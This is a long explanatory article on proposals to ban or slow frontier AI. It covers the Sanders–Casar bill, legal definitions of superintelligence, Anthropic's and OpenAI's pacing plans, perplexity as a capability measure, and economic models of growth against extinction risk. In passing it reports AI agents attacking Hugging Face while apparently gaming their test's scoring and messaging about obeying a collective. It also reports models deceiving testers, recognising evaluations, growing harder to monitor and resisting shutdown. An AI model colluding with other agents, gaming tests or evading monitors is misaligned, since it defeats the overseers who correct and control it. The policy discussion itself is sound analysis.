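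Meindertsma's examples of successful global agreements are the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the treaty banning blinding laser weapons. They show that countries can agree to give up a technology. But manufacturers could replace the chemicals and armies could do without the lasers, while a government that expects superintelligence to determine which country leads the world would be giving up much more.

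Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, came to favour a halt out of frustration with politics. The center's political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026, Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years and it would now take "a more blunt intervention". He had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours before he spoke, according to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

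Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and use the pause to make them more reliable, close security holes and help protect critical infrastructure. Narrow models, such as those that generate speech or predict the shapes of proteins, would be exempt. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

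A former British defence secretary made a security case for a ban in a commentary for RUSI. He once considered nuclear war the greatest danger facing humanity and now thinks superintelligence is a threat of similar scale.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would impose a halt, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. They had announced it on 3 September.

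The bill would ban any person or organisation from developing or deploying a system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, disempowerment includes overthrowing the federal government.

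Casar also emphasised the bill's treatment of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as an AI system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targeted recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

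Accounts differ on what would happen to a system with such a characteristic. Roll Call describes a ban, while The Next Web's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) describes the capacity for self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. According to the sponsors' summary, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. A ban would force companies to abandon such a model, while the other reading might allow them to repair it.

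After the bill's pause on advanced systems ended, any company building or selling them would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public release.

A person who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company that did so could face what they call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that this means forcing the company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business.

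The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, officials could not count on destroying one, so the bill would have to work by preventing its construction. Westover and Sheffield's criticism of case-by-case regulation, made in response to Dario Amodei's proposals, applies equally to the bill's approval system once the pause ends. The department could not judge whether a model was safe to approve if nobody can tell how dangerous it could become.

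Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Some AI safety campaigners are more hesitant. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

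The bill had no number when its sponsors introduced it. Casar was still promoting it on 30 November, when he responded to Amodei's latest essay by calling again for a ban. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The campaign group ControlAI drafted a similar British proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit superintelligence, restrict its precursors and commit the government to starting work on an international agreement. The bill has little chance of becoming law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills rarely get enough parliamentary time to pass.

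### Defining superintelligence in law

A law that punishes building superintelligence with prison must define the term more clearly than a campaign statement needs to, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of the American bill, have already changed its definition once. When they announced it in early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. If he was right, the bill's wording might have banned a product already on sale. The version introduced three weeks later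 covered systems that exceed human performance across most domains.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Could miss a dangerous system that has a few weak areas |
| Sanders–Casar summary, early September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains, or could disempower humanity | Might cover models already on sale |
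| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September 2026 | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Depends on which humans and which domains count |
| Proposed British amendment | AI that can, by itself, compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability | Hard to establish before an emergency |

Whether a model exceeds human performance depends on which people a regulator compares it with and how the regulator counts domains. A model might write better legal arguments than most adults but worse ones than a good barrister. It might outperform people in most domains if the regulator lists 50 academic disciplines, but in fewer than half if the list includes nursing, plumbing and childcare.

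Definitions based on dangerous abilities avoid these questions. Sobel has proposed one in an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, and according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, its definition of superintelligence could be the first in law. A definition of this kind would cover a system that was superb at hacking and deception but poor at everything else. But nobody can safely let a system try to overthrow a government to see whether it could, so officials would have to judge from smaller tests, which the system might recognise as tests.

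Both kinds of definition also describe a finished system, but a ban on development has to apply before the system is finished. Legislators therefore use training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance. The Sanders–Casar bill sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which GPT-4 probably exceeded in 2023. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill on testing advanced AI uses a threshold ten times higher, according to Congress Docket. Neither threshold is a level at which systems are known to become dangerous, and a fixed threshold would cover fewer dangerous systems each year as training methods improved.

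The list of precursors might be more practical, because officials can look for particular abilities in existing models. But some of these abilities are already common. Today's models can deceive people, at least in tests, so a literal ban on systems with that capacity might cover most of the industry. Legislators would have to specify how much deception would trigger the ban, and in what circumstances.

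A ban could still work despite these problems. A law could combine tests for particular abilities with a compute threshold set well below the level suspected to be dangerous. It would stop some harmless systems, but supporters of a halt think that tradeoff is worthwhile. They would have to persuade legislators to write a deliberately broad law, and broad laws give opponents more to attack.

### Theory, evidence and lost benefits

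Critics often object that the argument for a halt rests on theory. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so every claim about how one would behave is a prediction, and many of these predictions are based on analogies. Supporters reply that their opponents also rely on theory when they predict that methods that work on today's models will work on far stronger ones. They add that the only direct test would be to build a superintelligence and see what happened. Sanders answered the charge of alarmism by saying he would rather be called an alarmist than a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel".

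These replies justify using theory, but they do not show that Yudkowsky and Soares have the right one. Their comparison with evolution leaves out important differences. Developers can, if imperfectly, look inside a system, test it in thousands of artificial situations and correct a particular bad habit, none of which was possible in natural selection. Even if developers cannot choose a system's goals exactly, it does not follow that those goals will be lethal, since people with different values mostly live together without killing each other. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people are roughly equal in power, and that other species have fared much worse under humans. That is a serious reply, but it supports a substantial chance of disaster better than near certainty, though a substantial chance is enough for the Statement on Superintelligence.

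A second objection is that the evidence from today's models is mixed. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators recovered alarming messages between the agents, and Sanders' office quotes several, including "We should obey collective". Yet METR did not think the agents had any aim beyond learning how their test was scored. Companies' models also do a great deal of ordinary work as their users ask. The messages themselves are hard to interpret, because a model that has learned from science fiction may write like a character in it.

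Supporters of a halt say they would expect mixed evidence, since a weak system may behave well whatever its goals are. But if the behaviour of weak models is weak evidence of a superintelligence's goals, then so is the bad behaviour in July. The attack is better evidence about the developers, since OpenAI was slow to notice it. It therefore supports stricter controls on testing more directly than it supports a ban on superintelligence.

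The third objection is that a halt would give up enormous benefits. According to Common Dreams, Amodei calls a pause undesirable partly because of AI's "great benefits". He also believes developers can build AI safely, and fears that authoritarian states would build it first if others stopped.

Supporters reply that a halt would only postpone the benefits of superintelligence, whereas extinction would destroy them forever. They would also let much useful AI continue. Casar said that his bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Even Yudkowsky, in TIME, considered an exception for systems trained only on problems in biology, but would have dropped it if it complicated the ban. Hendrycks claims that frontier companies other than Google put few people on healthcare anyway, in some cases at most one, because they earn their money from writing software.

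The exemptions would reduce the loss but not remove it. A person who dies of cancer during a halt gets nothing from a cure discovered afterwards, and a general system might make discoveries that no narrow one could. Hendrycks' point about staffing is also weaker than it seems, since hospitals and drug companies can use general models that AI companies built for other purposes. Opponents of any slowdown have tried to calculate how much harm a delay would do. The amount depends heavily on how long the halt would last, which depends on what would end it.

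### What would justify lifting a halt

The Statement on Superintelligence would ban the development of superintelligence at least until scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build it. Amodei says that Anthropic would halt if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which puts the burden on those who want to stop. If researchers remained divided, the Statement's ban would stay in force, whereas under Amodei's standard Anthropic would continue.

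There is no broad consensus now that superintelligence would be safe. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median AI researcher gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. The Statement does not specify how much agreement would be enough, or who should measure it. Researchers would also have to reach that agreement without having tested a superintelligence, so they would need to rely on experiments with weaker systems and a theory explaining why the results would apply to a superintelligence.

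Even if the scientists were satisfied, the Statement's other condition, strong public support, would still have to be met. A safe superintelligence could still put most people out of work or give a few companies enormous power, and the public might reasonably refuse it. The Statement does not mention a vote or specify which countries' public should decide. A superintelligence built in California could affect people in Kenya, so approval by Americans alone would seem insufficient. PauseAI's demand for democratic control raises the same question.

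The Sanders–Casar bill sets no such conditions for lifting its ban, so Congress would have to change the law even if scientists agreed the danger had passed.

Yudkowsky and Soares would wait for a science of AI mature enough to predict a system's goals before anyone switches it on. They doubt that today's researchers could develop that science in any reasonable time, and suggest using biotechnology to produce more intelligent people who might.

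## The case for slowing down without stopping

Many people inside AI companies accept that a system could escape human control, but think developers can prevent this if safety work keeps up with capabilities. They want a way to slow down at the dangerous points without the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares call for. The companies first tried to arrange this on their own by promising to stop if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards.

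### Promises to stop at a threshold

Anthropic made the best-known promise in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic would test its models during training for abilities such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A model with such an ability would need the safeguards of the next level, for example stronger protection against theft. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

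A conditional promise like this appealed to people who disagreed about the size of the risk, because it would restrict developers only if the dangerous ability appeared. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. But each company chose its own threshold, judged its own models and could rewrite its policy.

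Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular reports on its models' risks. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

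Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the pledge. The new condition also leaves little of the old promise, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei himself.

### A joint slowdown, and the tools for one

In June 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a joint slowdown. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they had between 2021 and 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of research progress, but Anthropic took it as one of several signs that AI might soon build its own successors. In a passage that Scientific American quoted, the company wrote that this could happen "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

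Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or even pausing development, loosely modelled on the agreements that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), a real pause would require major companies in several countries, notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. The proposal was less firm than the headline suggested, because Anthropic gave few details and did not offer to pause first. Anthropic could have begun a pause alone under its 2023 policy, but the conditions it set in June would require the agreement of its rivals and of Beijing.

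Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* defended the warning but argued that the company had understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling them.

In July, employees of the frontier companies made a more modest request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. They warned that automated AI research could improve capabilities faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow everyone down together. They asked the American government to back international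 work on the technical methods and institutions needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. People with different views could sign because the request was limited, as with the one-sentence Statement of 2023. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly so that each company would know the others also saw a possible need to coordinate. The letter is good evidence that senior researchers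 want the option of slowing down, but it doesn't show how many would use that option now.

### Amodei's September plan

Amodei had explained in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, why he thought governments would struggle to respond in time. He compared them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that AI had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

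By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development as well as get governments to act faster. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similarly bad goals could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

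The first reason has some independent support, though the underlying figures come from Anthropic. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes an open-ended AI safety research project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers had five to seven days each. The models improved performance by 97 per cent and the researchers by 23 per cent. The comparison covers only two researchers and one project, and the article concedes that such results don't show when AI could take over the whole research process. The botnet forecast is Amodei's own judgement.

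He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act independently in any coherent way. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn from current models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

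1. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company gives a team of outside assessors, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
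3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

The first step supports the other two. A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have too, and embedded evaluators could confirm this. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to this step at once, and OpenAI followed.

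The second step needs help from governments. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law is meant to stop rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products.

### A speed limit in law

In November, Amodei moved from agreements between companies to legislation, outlining five principles for a law that would cover frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the principles in detail.

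1. *Risk assessments.* A company must assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when it starts to train the model or use it internally, as well as before release. It must also report serious incidents.
2. *Testing and audits.* Government agencies, or testers they license, examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators may block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
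3. *Embedded evaluators.* The law requires every frontier company to admit them.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* After training a much more capable model, a company must wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier model. A qualified agency may extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
5. *Pacing.* Regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

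Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on training compute. He proposes no specific thresholds and would have an agency such as the renamed American testing institute set them. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm from their negligence even when they comply with that law.

The fourth principle is the most specific. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If a company could use each new model to build a better one in 30 days, it could produce about 12 generations in a year. A 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 120 days and reduce that number to about three. If building a model took 180 days, the same wait would only reduce the number from about two a year to about 1.4. The rule would therefore slow development most when self-improvement was fastest,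 as Amodei intends.

Anthropic already applies a shorter, 14-day wait to its own models. In the 30-day example, that would still allow about eight generations a year. Amodei presents this and the company's other voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The other measures include moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and postponing Anthropic's next big training run.

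A wait limits how often a company can build on its newest model, but not how large each improvement is. The company could also keep using its previous model for research during the wait. And since the outline doesn't specify how much better a "much more capable" model must be, a developer might divide a large advance into several small ones that never trigger the rule. An agency could prevent this by measuring gains over a whole year, if it had a reliable way to measure them.

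### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal. Amodei is mainly concerned with how fast AI improves, whereas OpenAI wants "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers could raise the limits as they became more confident in their safety techniques, or as people became more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each capability threshold.

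Altman and Brockman want the test at the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as one milestone that might justify passing a limit.

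OpenAI argues that developers need shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. Its leaders complain that they have to make important safety decisions, such as pausing some of OpenAI's work in September, without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Their proposal also requires a shared measure of capability, and they favour perplexity.

### How perplexity works

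Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity measures how well it predicts the tokens that actually come. If a text has *N* tokens, and the model gave the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, … *p*<sub>*N*</sub> to the correct ones, then

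log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) ÷ *N*

perplexity = *e*<sup>log-perplexity</sup>

If a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the natural logarithms of those probabilities are about −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08. Their average, with the sign reversed, is the log-perplexity, 1.39. The perplexity is *e*<sup>1.39</sup>, or 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

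OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rose from about 37 to 40 per cent. At about 0.76, or 47 per cent, OpenAI's models began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50 per cent, but he doesn't know what they will be.

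He worries that the same thing could happen in AI research. Once a model is good enough to find simple ideas that people have overlooked, a wave of fundamental advances in training could begin "as soon as 2027". He doubts that monitoring would improve as quickly, even with AI's help. In a passage quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*, he proposes that developers commit not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone".

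### The weaknesses of perplexity as a yardstick

Mint's *Explained* lists four problems that Pachocki admits to. The most serious is that perplexity measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between them. A developer that reached the limit could also stop improving its model's predictions and keep improving its reasoning.

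Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose that two models predict the same file equally well, and the logarithms add up to −100 for each. If one model divides the file into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. If the other divides it into 125, it gets a better score, 0.8. Developers could correct for this by dividing by the size of the file instead of the number of tokens, as Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, has suggested. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, and the two companies could compare their results directly because they used the same data and tokens.

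Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* say a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Mathematical ability may have jumped at 0.76 because of better prediction, or because OpenAI was improving many other things at once.

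Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible log-perplexity. It cannot reach zero, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. As models approach the unknown minimum, log-perplexity will fall more slowly, and each fall may bring a larger gain in intelligence. Regulators could not simply space their thresholds evenly, because the step from 0.76 to 0.70 might matter much more than the step from 0.99 to 0.91.

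Outsiders also have trouble checking OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. If it published the code, outsiders could run the test, but other developers could train on the code and make their models look better than they were. An independent body could hold a secret test set for all developers.

Even so, perplexity may be more useful than the compute thresholds in current bills. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus noted that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. Perplexity reflects such gains when they improve prediction, which a fixed compute threshold cannot do. OpenAI also proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which could cover reasoning and dangerous skills.

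### Who would decide, and who would check

| Plan | Trigger | Who decides | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026 | A dangerous ability without the safeguards for it | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic | None in law |
| Anthropic's June 2026 statement | Not specified | Leading companies and their countries, together | Not specified, but others must be able to verify the slowdown | Not specified |
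| Amodei's September plan | Capabilities outrunning safety work | Companies, with government support | Embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| Amodei's November outline | A much more capable model, or a threshold passed without matching safety | A qualified public agency | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Regulators can block training, internal use or release |
| OpenAI's proposal | Successive thresholds, measured by perplexity and other tests | Companies, by agreement; society decides how far AI should surpass people | Not specified | Not specified |

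The two November proposals differ most in who has the final say. OpenAI's depends on an agreement between companies and gives governments no particular role, as Diario TI notes, whereas Amodei would give the decision to the state. The two could be combined by making OpenAI's measure one of the tests in Amodei's law. Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's use of perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

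### Missing numbers and missing enforcers

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not propose a first limit, name anyone to check that companies obey it, or suggest a penalty. The lack of a specific limit is especially odd because Pachocki had already identified a range in which he expects surprises. A provisional limit of 0.70 would have given other companies something to accept or dispute.

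Amodei's outline says who would enforce the rules but doesn't set the thresholds. This is reasonable, because a number written into law could soon be out of date, and an agency could revise it more easily than Congress. But Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has said it prefers to measure capabilities directly but hasn't named a concrete measure. In his response to the November outline, he also doubts that the risk assessments and audits would have much effect. A company could technically comply by writing a report that revealed little. The leading companies already test their models before release, so a law adds something only if a bad result has consequences.

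Regulators could impose those consequences if they had the power to block a model and were willing to use it against a company worth more than a trillion dollars. They would also need good information. Mowshowitz says that the evaluators now working inside the companies have not been given an employee's full access, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. A legal requirement would have the same problem unless it specified what evaluators must be able to see.

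### Self-interest and incumbents

Suspicion of Anthropic's motives grew after it sold shares to the public. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative columnist's attack on the plan, points to the company's recent stock-market listing at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It argues that the proposed rules would give power over the whole industry to evaluators with financial and personal ties to Anthropic and its investors.

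Critics can also point to Anthropic's prospectus, in which, according to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The company then postponed its next training run anyway. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that its shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before Amodei's November essay, and rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on the news. Investors may have thought that the rules would favour Anthropic, or that a six-week delay was harmless, but we cannot tell which from one morning's trading.

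The listing may also make Anthropic less open. Until 14 December it is in a quiet period, when securities law restricts what a newly listed company can say. Mowshowitz thinks this could explain why Anthropic has not published perplexity scores, as OpenAI has. He also worries that shareholders could sue over any figure missing from the prospectus.

None of this shows that the proposed rules are bad. A company can profit from a sensible law, and Amodei's outline includes measures that a company seeking protection would normally oppose, such as stricter state laws and continued liability. Critics are right that connected evaluators have a conflict of interest, but lawmakers could address it by barring testers from taking money from the companies they test, or by leaving the most important tests to public agencies.

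Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that complicated rules suit large companies that can afford many lawyers. He also says, in remarks reported by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies only partly answers the first objection. A startup could ignore the rules until it approached the frontier, but then it would have to meet the same requirements as Anthropic with far less money.

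However, capability thresholds would sometimes hurt the company with the best model most, because it would reach each threshold first and have to wait while its rivals caught up. Officials could abuse a power to block models, but each company's executives now make the same decisions with less outside scrutiny. Amodei would require regulators to follow a defined administrative process, and a law could add a right of appeal to the courts.

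### Too little, too late

Supporters of a ban make the opposite complaint, with safety experts arguing in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. The article does credit him with offering more detail and firmer limits than other large AI companies have. Representative Casar replied to Amodei's essay that laws are better than blog posts.

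Timing is a serious difficulty for both November proposals. Pachocki thinks the rapid advances could begin in 2027. By then Congress would have to pass a law, an agency would have to set thresholds, and testers would have to learn how to apply them. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Voluntary waits can start sooner, but Amodei argues that one company's refusal could endanger everyone, so he wants compulsory rules.

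A defender of pacing can reply that a ban would face the same Congress and even stronger opposition, and that a 60-day wait would slow self-improvement more than a permanent ban that never became law. This works only if the waits leave enough time to solve the safety problems, and 60 to 90 days is very short if those problems are as hard as Yudkowsky thinks. The agency could extend the waits, but it would need a reason to end an extension as well as to begin one.

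According to Mowshowitz, Amodei does not explain why he thinks developers can build AI safely, or how Anthropic would learn that it was wrong and keep his promise to stop. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by every relevant company and country. Such a pause would remove Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, leaving only his hopes for AI's benefits and his confidence that people can build it safely as reasons to keep building.

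## The case against any slowdown

AI's benefits are also the main reason some people oppose any slowdown, though these opponents disagree about the danger. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the risk is negligible and that a slowdown would therefore prevent nothing. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate on pausing, takes the risk seriously but fears that a long pause would do more damage than it prevented. President Trump puts American advantage over China first. If the risk were proved to be high, Huang's argument would fail, but Barnett would still not know how to end a pause, and Trump would still need persuading that China would join one.

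### Growth against extinction

If AI would make people richer or healthier, delaying it would postpone those gains, and economists have tried to weigh that loss against the risk. The best-known attempt is *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. He imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at an annual rate *g* but has a probability *d* of killing everyone in each year of use, and asks how long a society should keep it running.

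One more year of use raises consumption by a fraction *g*. It also puts everyone's life at risk, so Jones needs a price for life in the same units. A typical American figure for the value of a year of life is about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption. If *v* stands for this ratio, another year of AI costs *d* × *v* and brings a benefit of *g*. The society should continue until the two are equal, which happens when

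*v* = *g* ÷ *d*

The ratio *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones starts with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. *v* then rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption grows.

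Suppose that *g* is 10 per cent, about five times the long-run American growth rate, and *d* is 1 per cent. The society should stop when *v* reaches 10. To get there from 6, the logarithm of consumption has to rise by 4, which means consumption grows by a factor of *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55. At 10 per cent a year, that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving all 40 is *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 67 per cent, so the society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

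The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If *d* is 2 per cent, *g* ÷ *d* is only 5, and since *v* is already 6, the society should never switch the AI on. Jones describes both values of *d* as "completely made up".

The answer also changes if extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. Economists measure this with gamma, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When gamma is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, Jones's formula for well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. Infinite wealth would raise a person's well-being only from 6 to 7, a gain of one sixth, which is a poor reason to risk extinction. With *d* back at 1 per cent, the society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. With a gamma of 3, it should stop after about two and a half years.

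### Growth against extinction when AI also saves lives

An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure diseases. Jones's second model includes this possibility and replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at adoption. The table shows the highest risk that would be worth taking. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
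|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (gamma 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (gamma 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (gamma 3) | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer life raises the acceptable risk so much because, in the model, additional years of life do not lose value as quickly as additional money does. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so the two can offset each other directly.

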